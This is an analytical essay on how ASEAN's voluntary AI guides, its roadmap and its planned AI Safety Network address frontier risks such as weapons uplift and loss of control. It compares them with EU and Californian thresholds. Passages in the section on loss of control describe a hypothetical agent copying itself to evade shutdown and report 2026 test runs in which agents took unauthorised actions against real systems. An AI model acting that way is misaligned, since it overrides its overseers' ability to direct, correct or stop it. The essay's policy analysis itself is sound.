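# Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk in Southeast Asian Regional Guidance

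## ASEAN, its guidance and the meaning of frontier risk

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Since 2024 it has published voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence for companies and governments in the region. Most of that guidance concerns everyday matters such as transparency, fairness, privacy and fraud. A short passage in the 2025 text covers "frontier" risks, including AI help with weapons and AI systems that escape human control, under a heading that marks them "for future consideration". The most capable AI models come mostly from companies in the United States and China, and none comes from Southeast Asia. People who follow the region's policy disagree about whether the region should do more about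 the gravest risks from these models.

### How ASEAN issues guidance

Five states founded ASEAN in Bangkok in 1967, and its membership grew slowly. Timor-Leste applied in 2011 and became the eleventh member only on 26 October 2025, as ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025) records. Two rules in ASEAN's *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) shape its work on AI. Article 20 bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so in practice one unwilling government can hold up a text. If consensus fails, the Summit of heads of state and government may choose another way to decide. Article 2 commits members not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. Unlike the European Union, ASEAN has no body that can pass a law over a member's objection. Its members do sign binding treaties, for instance on trade and nuclear weapons, but the AI guides are not treaties.

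ASEAN ministers who share a subject meet as a "sectoral ministerial body", and the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting handles AI. It joined the ASEAN Charter's list of these bodies on 13 December 2019 (ASEAN, 2020). Its predecessor, a meeting of telecommunications ministers, sat in ASEAN's economic branch, while the defence ministers and the commission for the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone sat in the political and security branch. AI guidance therefore comes from ministers who otherwise deal mostly with telecoms and data. The February 2024 joint statement that endorsed the first guide also reported progress on mobile roaming, 5G networks and online scams (ASEAN, 2024).

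Singapore has done most of the drafting. Its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), led work on the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (the 2024 Guide) and consulted member states, partner governments and companies. The ministers endorsed the guide in a single paragraph at their meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024, and welcomed a proposal for a standing working group. Senior officials set up that group in Phnom Penh the following month, with IMDA as chair, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. The group then wrote the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (the 2025 Guide), which came out on 17 January 2025. IMDA lists the United States, China, the European Union, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners, so some makers of frontier models can give it their views.

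ASEAN's endorsement of its AI guides creates no duty for governments to follow them, and companies that ignore them face no fines. ASEAN (2024) calls adoption of the first guide "voluntary" and adds that the text "does not replace or supersede any existing or upcoming laws". The 2025 Guide lists its recommendations under "Areas for ASEAN to explore" (ASEAN, 2025). ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, described the first guide as a practical manual for organisations rather than a policy playbook for governments. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which lobbies for American companies in the region, says in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* that the first guide's effect depends on how closely member states refer to it when they write their own strategies.

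Some national documents do refer to ASEAN's guidance. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a survey of the region's AI policy, reports that Brunei's planned guidelines borrow from ASEAN's. The ASEAN guides can have an effect mainly through such borrowing. Their choice of topics therefore has some weight, because a risk that ASEAN leaves out will not reach national documents by that route.

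### Frontier models and frontier risk

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from translation to programming, and other companies can build products on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, was one in mid-2026. Many general-purpose models are below the frontier. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) place the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere there, based on the estimated computation behind their models. Models also lose frontier status as more capable ones appear. Chua and colleagues note that GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model of 2022, might have counted as frontier on release but is now commonplace.

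Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them. For example, a person with little training might make a biological weapon with a model's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that governments initiated at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, is devoted to risks of this kind. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous year's edition covered, and leaves them to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. Three of these four topics are among the six risks on which the 2025 Guide concentrates.

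Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems, such as a cyberattack that leaves a country without electricity for weeks. Frontier risk is defined by the source of the harm rather than its size, so it includes severe harms that are far from catastrophic, such as a fraud ring using a frontier model to empty thousands of bank accounts. Chua and colleagues include low probability in their definition of catastrophic risk and limit it to larger harms, such as the irreversible collapse of civilisation. It seems better to leave probability out of the definition, since people disagree about how likely such events are.

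A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable harm on this scale, such as guiding a beginner through the steps of growing a pathogen. Researchers can measure it with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with only the internet. The difference between their results is the model's contribution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than proof that the models do help.

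Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) might copy itself to servers around the world and keep working after its developer tried to shut it down. Definitions differ in strictness. Bengio and colleagues require that the system operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents alongside that definition, requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment, a system's tendency to act against human intentions or values, is one way control could fail.

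Real events so far fall below both thresholds. Schwab and colleagues cite accounts from July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two developers described agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. People could still end the runs, so this was not full loss of control, but such conduct makes the idea less abstract than it was when ASEAN wrote its guides.

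Rules about frontier risk need a trigger, and two kinds are in use. One is the capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator must add safeguards. For example, a company might commit to adding filters and tightening security before release if it cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated documents describing broadly similar plans in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary.

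A compute threshold uses the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a 2025 Californian law applies the term "frontier model" only to those above 10²⁶, ten times as many. Developers can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer on each answer, and the training total does not include this extra computation.

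Thresholds with legal force are still rare. Schwab and colleagues searched the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, of which Singapore was the only ASEAN member. Outside the EU, they found no binding rule that requires model developers to evaluate their models. The lack of such a requirement in ASEAN's guides is therefore ordinary.

The last term, open-weight model, means a model that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. SEA-LION, a family of language models from Singapore's national AI programme, is an example from the region. Its makers intend it for ordinary uses, but releasing a model this way matters a good deal for frontier risk. Once other people have downloaded the parameters, the developer cannot refuse their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model, as it could if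 the model ran only on its own servers.

### Two senses of "AI safety"

Chua and colleagues call AI safety "a nebulous concept", and much of the confusion comes from the term having two meanings. They use the broad one, which covers fairness, transparency and accountability as well as technical reliability. In this sense, a safe system works properly, treats people fairly and keeps their data secure. In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable models, through work such as testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping systems under control.

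The narrow sense of frontier risk is known in the region. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda, *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has a section on loss-of-control risk assessment, and Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore all have nominees on the advisory panel that reviewed the report by Bengio and colleagues.

In the 2024 Guide, ASEAN asks those who make and operate self-driving cars for "mechanisms for the human driver to easily resume manual driving whenever they wish". A rule of the narrow kind might instead prohibit developers from releasing a model that gives novices working help with a biological weapon. A document can have "safety" in its headings and include many rules like the first but none like the second.

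A model can also do well on the first kind without doing well on the second. A model that answers every question accurately, without bias, and while protecting the user's data would pass any test of the broad kind, but its accuracy would be dangerous if a user asked about nerve agents. The two kinds also require different people to act. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them. A Thai bank that puts a chatbot on its website can check what the chatbot tells customers about loans, but it has no practical way to find out what the underlying model can reveal about pathogens, let alone remove that capability. Guidance written mainly for companies like the bank will therefore tend to focus on matters like loan advice.

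### The region's place in the supply chain

Southeast Asia takes part in most stages of the AI industry except the training of frontier models. Malaysia does 13 percent of the world's outsourced assembly, testing and packaging of chips, according to *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia host data centres, many of which serve foreign cloud and AI companies. Local developers adapt models to languages that the leading Western models handle poorly. SEA-LION supports eleven languages, from Burmese to Vietnamese, ThaiLLM is a Thai public project, and PhoGPT, from the Vietnamese company VinAI, was trained on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese text. None of these is a frontier model, and the region, whose population Chua and colleagues put at over 700 million, imports frontier models from the United States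 and, at lower prices, from China. This supply can stop at short notice. In June 2026, according to Wong and colleagues, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5, to US nationals, and later lifted the order. Schwab and colleagues write that a state in this position must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

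The first question is whether ASEAN's guidance addresses frontier risk, in the narrow sense of safety, or only mentions it. The second is whether a region that packages the chips, houses the servers and buys the finished models has reason to take up that risk, and enough leverage to achieve anything by doing so. Leverage here means the ability to change what a developer, cloud company or foreign government does.

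## What the ASEAN guides and roadmap say about frontier risk

ASEAN has set out its approach to AI mainly in three texts. The 2024 Guide is for companies, the 2025 Guide is for policymakers and covers generative AI, and the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030)* is a plan for governments. The fullest treatment of frontier risk is one page of the 2025 Guide. That page is more than a mention only if following the advice around it would change what companies and ministries do.

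### The 2024 Guide

ASEAN's 2024 Guide covers "traditional" AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Traditional AI here means systems that recommend, filter or predict, such as a program that ranks job applicants or estimates a hospital bill. Most of the guide does not apply directly to frontier models because they generate text, code and images. Neither the quoted phrase nor the guide's definitions make clear whether the guide covers dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes.

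ASEAN addresses the guide to developers, deployers, academics and anyone else who wants to use AI, and adds two chapters for governments. But most of the practical advice is for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, whether they built it or bought it. ASEAN advises them to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, test for bias and keep records of where their data came from. The chapter for national governments is about training workers, supporting start-ups, funding research and raising public awareness. In a bulletin for businesses, ASEAN (2024) called the guide's approach "market-driven", which seems right.

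The advice rests on seven principles. An AI system should be open about how it works, fair, safe from attack and accident, designed around people's interests ("human-centricity"), careful with personal data and dependable, and someone should answer for what it does. Frontier risk would fit best under security and safety. There ASEAN asks deployers to assess known risks, ensure that people can step in when a system makes an unsafe decision, and protect systems against attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Some wording elsewhere is broad enough to cover much worse harms. Under human-centricity, for instance, ASEAN opposes using AI "for malicious purposes", but its example is the "dark pattern", a design trick such as a default setting that shares a customer's data.

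ASEAN's guidance comes closest to addressing severe harm in its method for rating risk. Deployers rate each system by the probability and severity of the harm it could cause. They can also consider how many people it affects and whether the damage can be undone. Systems that rate low on both probability and severity can run with little human intervention, while those that rate high on either need careful evaluation and close human control. A model with a tiny chance of contributing to an epidemic would therefore count as high risk because of the severity of the harm.

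The grid would still do little about such a model. Deployers decide for themselves what "harm" means in their sector, and a bank or an online shop has no reason to consider epidemics. ASEAN prescribes more human involvement as risk rises, up to the "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which the AI system only makes recommendations and a person decides. That suits a system that suggests diagnoses, because a doctor can catch its mistakes. It does not protect against someone who uses a model to make a nerve agent, because the person deciding how to use the model's output is the one who intends harm.

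The guidance on human involvement is more relevant to loss of control. An annex contains a risk-assessment template that ASEAN adapted from a self-assessment guide by Singapore's data protection regulator. One of its questions is how staff would take over a safety-critical system, or whether the system could safely disengage itself. The suggested practice is a "graceful shutdown". This is sensible for a factory robot, but it assumes that the system will not work around the people who try to stop it.

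The rest of the template follows the guide's chapters, starting with the purpose of the system and going on to internal governance, human oversight and daily operation. Each question has a list of practices to "consider" beside it and a blank space for the answer. More than twenty questions deal with operations, including personal data, the origin of datasets, bias and explainability. ASEAN leaves organisations to judge which questions are relevant to their business.

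Generative AI appears near the end, where ASEAN recommends that a new working group adapt the guide to it. The text describes six risks:

- convincing mistakes, such as wrong medical advice
- false information at scale
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- copyright infringement
- leaks of private or confidential data
- biases that a model picks up from its training data

The fraud risk also includes "malicious activities", but the examples are deepfakes and phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) without the usual spelling mistakes. None of the six risk descriptions includes weapons, attacks on essential services or a system that people cannot stop.

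The 2024 Guide makes one observation that people who work on frontier risk would recognise. It says twice that AI capabilities are "quickly outpacing" the tools for monitoring and checking them. In response, it recommends that deployers assess risks regularly, which they would presumably do with the same tools.

### Section 2.2 of the 2025 Guide

The 2025 Guide partly fills the gap with section 2.2, "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", which takes up one of its 52 pages. ASEAN asks policymakers to be "cognisant" of frontier risks, which it defines as risks around "the use, controllability, and value-alignment of highly advanced Gen AI systems". This definition is looser than the usual one because it doesn't require the risks to be severe.

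ASEAN's concern about use is that people could obtain "dangerous information" from generative AI, such as information about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This could make malicious actors more capable, and ASEAN gives biological weapons and effective cyberattacks as examples. This is a fair summary of the idea behind uplift studies. The same paragraph also covers scams, fraud and deepfake pornography, which are serious crimes that the guide already includes among its six everyday risks. Putting them beside biological weapons makes it harder to see that weapons might need a different response.

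ASEAN reports that experts disagree about when, or whether, AI could become fully independent of human constraint, but that there is "broad consensus" that current technology cannot pose such risks. The guide cites no source for this claim where it appears. The most likely source is the interim 2024 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, which is in the guide's list of works consulted. The claim was about the models of early 2025, and the tests of July 2026, in which agents acted against real systems, have made it harder to make the same claim now. The claim also covers only loss of control. ASEAN does not claim any consensus that current models are harmless as a source of help with weapons or hacking.

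ASEAN's concern about misalignment is that "agentic, self-improving AI systems" could work without human oversight and harm human interests "in the longer term". (The sentence refers to "such goals" without having mentioned any, so a phrase was probably lost in editing.) The focus on self-improvement makes the scenario more remote than it has to be, because agents with fixed abilities, which companies already sell, could also act against their users' wishes. The introduction may help explain why ASEAN treats the risk as distant. It describes generative AI systems as tools for "inferring statistical trends" that are neither self-aware nor intelligent.

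The page then covers "systemic" risks, by which ASEAN means wide, slow effects on jobs, privacy, energy use and water. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, as the legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, which is close to what ASEAN calls frontier risk.

ASEAN gives two reasons for leaving all of this to the future. One is that the six everyday risks are "present-term" and well documented, while frontier risks are possible long-term effects. The other, in the executive summary, is that they "are not widespread in ASEAN at this time", where "they" could mean the risks or the advanced models. The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* applies the phrase to the technology. On that reading the reason is weak, because anyone in Jakarta with an account can use a model hosted in Virginia.

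Section 2.2 closes with a call for "continued study". It does not specify what would prompt a move from study to action, such as a test result, an incident or a date. A capability threshold could serve as that trigger. For example, ASEAN could have written that it would reconsider the matter once a developer reported that it could not rule out its model giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Several developers reported roughly this within the same year.

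### The nine areas of recommendation

After section 2.2, ASEAN recommends regional action in nine areas and deliberately leaves out national policy. Each area ends with a list of things for ASEAN "to explore", and the phrase "frontier risks" appears only in the area on security.

The three proposals in that area are for ASEAN to encourage bug bounties (payments to people who find and report flaws), share information about attacks, and write guidelines on "security by design", which means building protection into a system from the start. The guidelines should "consider frontier risks related to security", and the examples are AI-written phishing emails and code. This connects with the worry about cyberattacks in section 2.2, but guidelines of this type help a company protect its own AI system and do not limit what a model will do for an attacker. The word "frontier" here also covers phishing,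 which is one of the everyday risks from 2024.

The area on safety and alignment research best matches the passages on control and misalignment. ASEAN acknowledges that experts still debate technical methods to "guarantee system behaviours" and that more research is needed. It proposes forums where researchers from member states can share their work, agree on regional priorities and avoid duplicating each other. It also wants to use the region's national AI safety institutes to join international discussions. These steps are useful, but members need research to share, and ASEAN does not propose any funding, research agenda or date. In practice, most of the research would come from Singapore.

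ASEAN could begin to address frontier risk most easily through testing. It notes that scientists and governments see third-party testing as important, but that reliable methods are still in development and there are too few independent testers. It mainly proposes regional benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions, to check models for "safety, fairness, and performance". The benchmarks should reflect the region's languages, cultures and values. ASEAN also suggests an agreed list of testing tools and gives Project Moonshot as an example. This free toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore runs benchmarks and automates red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong.

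Such a toolkit could run a benchmark on virology or hacking as well as one on Thai manners, but ASEAN does not suggest this. A full test of dangerous capabilities would be much harder, because it needs specialists, secure handling of the questions and often early access to the model, which only the developer can give. A simple screening of models already on sale in the region does not need early access.

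In the area on accountability, ASEAN recommends that developers, cloud providers, deployers and users agree on who is responsible for what, perhaps in a voluntary framework. This should align with international practice where "relevant and useful", and ASEAN's example is the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries adopted for advanced AI in 2023. In that code, governments ask developers to pay attention to whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have offensive cyber capabilities or copy themselves. A regional framework that followed the code closely would cover most of section 2.2. However, the 2025 Guide does not mention this part of the code, and the phrase "relevant and useful" would easily allow a framework to leave it out.

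Under trusted development and deployment, ASEAN proposes guidelines on safety practice and common rules on what developers disclose, which it compares to food labels. Evaluation should show whether a system meets "their desired level of safety", meaning the level the organisation itself wants. The guide's restatement of the safety principle also lets developers and deployers determine what level of risk is acceptable. A company could follow this advice fully without writing down any capability it would consider too dangerous to release.

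Incident reporting could in principle catch severe harm. ASEAN wants a common understanding of what an AI incident is and how organisations should track it, with more reporting for more severe cases. It does not propose a duty to report, a deadline or an authority to receive reports. Incident reporting could also miss dangers found before release. If a developer finds that its unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, most definitions would not count the finding as an incident because nobody has been harmed yet.

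The remaining areas have little to do with frontier risk. Content provenance, meaning technical ways to show where a picture or video came from, addresses the deepfakes in section 2.2 but not the weapons. The data area covers datasets in regional languages and personal data protection. "AI for public good" consists of a collection of good examples and public education.

In the conclusion, ASEAN writes that the challenges of generative AI "do not outweigh the substantial opportunities" and repeats that the recommendations are voluntary. It does not return to section 2.2. The four case studies in the appendix are PhoGPT, ThaiLLM, Project Moonshot and the internal ethics programme of the consultancy Accenture. PhoGPT has 3.7 billion parameters, a small fraction of a frontier model's, and the Thai government is spending about three million US dollars on ThaiLLM. Guidance that uses these as its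 examples of AI development will naturally concentrate on language coverage and access.

The 2025 Guide's list of consulted works includes the EU's AI Act, which has a compute threshold, the 2023 US executive order on AI, which required developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the declaration that leaders issued at the 2024 summit in Seoul. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, three days after the guide came out. The drafters therefore had examples of thresholds and chose not to use any. The guide names Accenture as its only outside source of expert advice, and also relies on Accenture for its estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly six trillion Singapore dollars to the Asia-Pacific region.

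### The Responsible AI Roadmap

The Roadmap, which ASEAN (2025) published soon after the 2025 Guide, covers 2025 to 2030. DAI, an American development contractor, produced it with funding from the US Agency for International Development, and the consultancy Access Partnership developed its method. The Roadmap is meant to help governments adopt AI and govern it responsibly, with more emphasis on adoption.

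The roadmap contains 38 action areas. Fifteen are for ASEAN as a whole and 23 are for individual states, in three groups by readiness. None of the 38 titles refers to frontier models, weapons, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Some are broad enough to cover these topics, such as "Strengthen cybersecurity policies, mechanisms, and toolkits to mitigate AI risks". But ASEAN's eight priorities suggest a different emphasis. They are public-sector skills, start-ups, digital infrastructure, community engagement, data-sharing platforms, dialogue on governance, cross-border projects and participation in global forums. Those forums could lead ASEAN to discuss frontier risk if other countries put it on the agenda.

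The Roadmap's numerical thresholds measure how prepared a country is to use AI, so a more dangerous model would not change any score. A government scores itself on 40 criteria in four groups of ten, with up to three points per criterion. In each group, a total of 10 or less makes the country "emerging", 11 to 20 "promising" and 21 or more "advanced". The score determines which actions ASEAN suggests. For example, an "emerging" country might start by writing a national AI strategy.

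ASEAN presents the timetable as neither "an obligation nor a constraint". The document explains that talks with AI experts in the region showed that top-down approaches "seldom deliver results", because members differ so much in money, institutions and politics. It also says that governments tend to give responsible AI a lower priority than projects that attract venture capital. If this is true of fairness and privacy, which voters and customers care about, it must be even more true of frontier risk.

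### Instruments with thresholds or duties

ASEAN's guidance lacks binding rules, which is not unusual. Comparing it with instruments that do set thresholds or duties shows what it would have to contain to affect frontier risk.

| Instrument | Who it applies to | What they have to do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Law; duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
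| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers of such models that sign it | Define levels of risk for weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation; go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Voluntary way to comply with the Act; published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework with capability thresholds (large developers); report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Law; in effect since January 2026, fines up to $1 million per violation |
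| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies that signed, sixteen of them at the start | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay below them | Voluntary; May 2024 |
| ASEAN's 2025 Guide | Policymakers, at regional level | Be aware of frontier risks; share research | Voluntary; January 2025 |

California's law also defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. ASEAN includes the same ideas in section 2.2 but sets no numerical thresholds.

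Even the strictest of these instruments let companies decide, in their own published frameworks, which capabilities are too dangerous. The compute thresholds in the EU and California only determine which developers have duties, and the authorities check whether those developers have a framework and follow it. ASEAN could therefore have written something similar without its own biologists. With the knowledge available in January 2025, the guide could have recommended that members prefer models whose developers have published capability thresholds, as a voluntary measure like the rest of the guide.

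Consensus decision-making does not fully explain the omission. The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code are also voluntary, yet both are specific about weapons or thresholds. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore had already agreed to similar language when they joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, in which governments expressed their intention to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier models would be severe without adequate safeguards. The text that all ASEAN members wrote together eight months later contains no such language. The published documents do not show whether other members objected or nobody raised it.

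### Is it near silence?

"Near silence" is accurate for the 2024 Guide but too harsh for the 2025 Guide, which names the main frontier risks correctly for the time. The Phnom Penh Post reported the addition. The better criticism is that the 2025 Guide's recommendations barely depend on these risks. Without section 2.2, the nine areas of recommendation could stand unchanged, except that the security guidelines would lose a half-sentence on frontier risks and the proposal on alignment research would lose some of its motivation.

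ASEAN's defenders can reasonably argue that a first text has to name a risk before later texts can deal with it, and ASEAN calls the 2025 Guide "a foundation" for future work. This argument can be checked against two texts from January 2026. ASEAN's digital ministers met their Japanese counterpart in Hanoi on 15 January. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) is about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and refers to the two guides in their existing form. The ASEAN ministers adopted their own declaration a day later. According to *Hanoi Digital Declaration*, a summary by Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, its AI commitments include sharing good practice on infrastructure, exploring uses, and setting up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision.

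In November 2026 ASEAN went further and signed a treaty, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. *ASEAN members sign digital economic framework agreement* (Ariffin, 2026) describes it as the first legally binding digital pact for the whole region. It sets common rules on trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*), and governments want it to start in early 2027. The early projects are digital payments, digital identities and electronic trade documents. ASEAN can evidently agree on binding digital rules when its members expect to make money from them.

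The main candidate for a follow-up on safety is ASEAN AI Safe, a network that leaders agreed to establish in a declaration at their October 2025 summit in Kuala Lumpur. The opening of the declaration reaffirms a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025).

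## What the ASEAN AI Safety Network and national laws add

ASEAN AI Safe began as a Malaysian project. According to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a press release from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, the region's digital ministers approved the idea in Bangkok in January 2025, the same month the 2025 Guide came out. Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members. Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and listed the network among its "Priority Economic Deliverables", so the project began as economic policy. Leaders adopted the declaration in October.

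### What the leaders agreed

Participation in the ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and the declaration is not binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary for civil society groups. The network is supposed to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and help governments develop safeguards. It supports the meeting of senior digital officials, who prepare the ministers' decisions, and the working group on AI governance that wrote the 2025 Guide.

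These powers are modest. Suppose researchers in Bangkok discovered that a popular model explains how to break into a power company's network when asked in Thai but refuses in English. Through ASEAN AI Safe they could quickly warn ten other governments, a job nobody is now clearly responsible for. The network could not make the developer fix the fault or even reply.

The leaders asked ministers to work out an operating framework and a "sustainable" way to fund the network, and asked Malaysia to submit a formal proposal. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes plans for a permanent secretariat in Malaysia, overseen by a Governing Council of senior officials from the member states.

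The network's partners include other ASEAN bodies, civil society, universities, industry and ASEAN's "dialogue partners", the outside powers with which it has formal relations, such as the United States, China and Japan. Industry partners matter most for frontier risk because tests before release depend on their cooperation, which the arrangement does not require.

### Safety mostly in the broad sense

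CADE lists the risks that the leaders had in mind as misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity among members. The first two come from the everyday risks in the ASEAN guides. The last is a weakness of governments rather than a danger of AI. "Cross-border harms" is broad enough to cover both a scam run from a call centre in the next country and an epidemic that someone started with a model's help.

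Neither CADE's nor MyDIGITAL's summary of the network mentions frontier models, dangerous capabilities, testing before release or loss of control. Both summaries are short, so the declaration may mention one of these topics in passing, but it would be odd for both to omit a threshold or a testing requirement. A voluntary network would also have no means of enforcing either.

MyDIGITAL says the network will be guided by the two guides, the Roadmap and ASEAN's digital masterplan. The network therefore inherits section 2.2 of the 2025 Guide, which is labelled "for future consideration". ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, has tied the network most closely to the Roadmap, calling the declaration a step towards carrying it out in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026). Officials who start from the Roadmap's 38 action areas will have years of work on skills,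 start-ups and data-sharing before they reach anything about weapons.

In the same speech, Kao came closer to the idea of loss of control than the ASEAN texts on the network do. He told his audience in Shanghai that there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans", but he didn't say what the network would do to prevent it.

The network could organise the forums for alignment research in the 2025 Guide, which had no organiser. MyDIGITAL includes AI safety research among the network's purposes. If a Vietnamese or Indonesian university wanted to test models for help with cyberattacks and compare results with Singapore, ASEAN AI Safe would be the obvious place to go. Its mandate allows work on frontier risk but does not require it.

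### A slow start

The Business Council expected the headquarters to open early in 2026, once ministers had approved Malaysia's detailed proposal. The ministers met in Hanoi in mid-January and endorsed the leaders' declaration. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and said the network would work on "capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguard measures" (The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026)).

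ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) also places the network under the working group on AI governance. In it, ministers agreed to strengthen "collective safety efforts under the lead of" the working group, with ASEAN AI Safe as an example of a "supporting mechanism". Malaysia will host the secretariat, but Singapore chairs the working group, so a Malaysian proposal on dangerous capabilities would probably need Singapore's backing to succeed. That backing may not be hard to get, since Singapore does more work on the subject than any other member.

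Six months after the Hanoi meeting, the network still did not formally exist. On 18 July, Kao said that it "will be formally established within this year", but he gave no date, budget or number of staff. Leaders had not mentioned it in the digital and economic parts of their May summit statement, though those parts covered a shared computing facility, a cybersecurity team and a proposed AI hub for small businesses.

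Delays like this are common in ASEAN and do not show that members have lost interest. In the May statement, leaders were also still looking forward to the opening of a regional centre for public health emergencies that they had announced in 2020. But a delay of a year or more is a serious problem for frontier risk, because the models the network will face when it opens will be far more capable than those of October 2025, and its guiding documents were written before then.

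Japanese help may speed up the network's work. At the ASEAN–Japan summit on 17 November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a new partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam reported in *ASEAN* (2026). Japan has had an AI safety institute since 2024, so it could offer experience in testing models, which most of the network's members lack. Whether the partnership will cover dangerous capabilities or mainly ordinary reliability and cybersecurity depends on what the two sides fund.

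### AI at the 2026 summits

The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026 and made AI for small businesses one of its themes. In the statement from the 48th ASEAN summit, held in Cebu on 8 May, leaders called AI a "transformative tool" for small firms and health services (ASEAN, 2026). They looked forward to a declaration on "AI-Powered MSME Growth" (micro, small and medium enterprises) and welcomed a Philippine proposal for a hub to give such firms AI tools, training and advice. The statement also covers AI in hospitals, schools and the media.

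The emphasis is understandable because small firms make up about 95 percent of the region's businesses, and many of them would gain more from a decent translation tool than from a paper on misalignment. But it means that leaders talked mainly about expanding the use of AI when they discussed it in May.

The region's public computing is far from the frontier. In the statement, leaders welcomed ASEAN's first shared high-performance computing facility, which runs at 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed it would need about 75 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 750 years to reach California's. Machines of this type usually run faster at the lower precision that AI training uses, but even a tenfold gain would leave more than seven years for the EU figure. ASEAN could therefore adopt either threshold without affecting its shared facility,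 and the burden would fall on companies that train elsewhere or rent much larger data centres.

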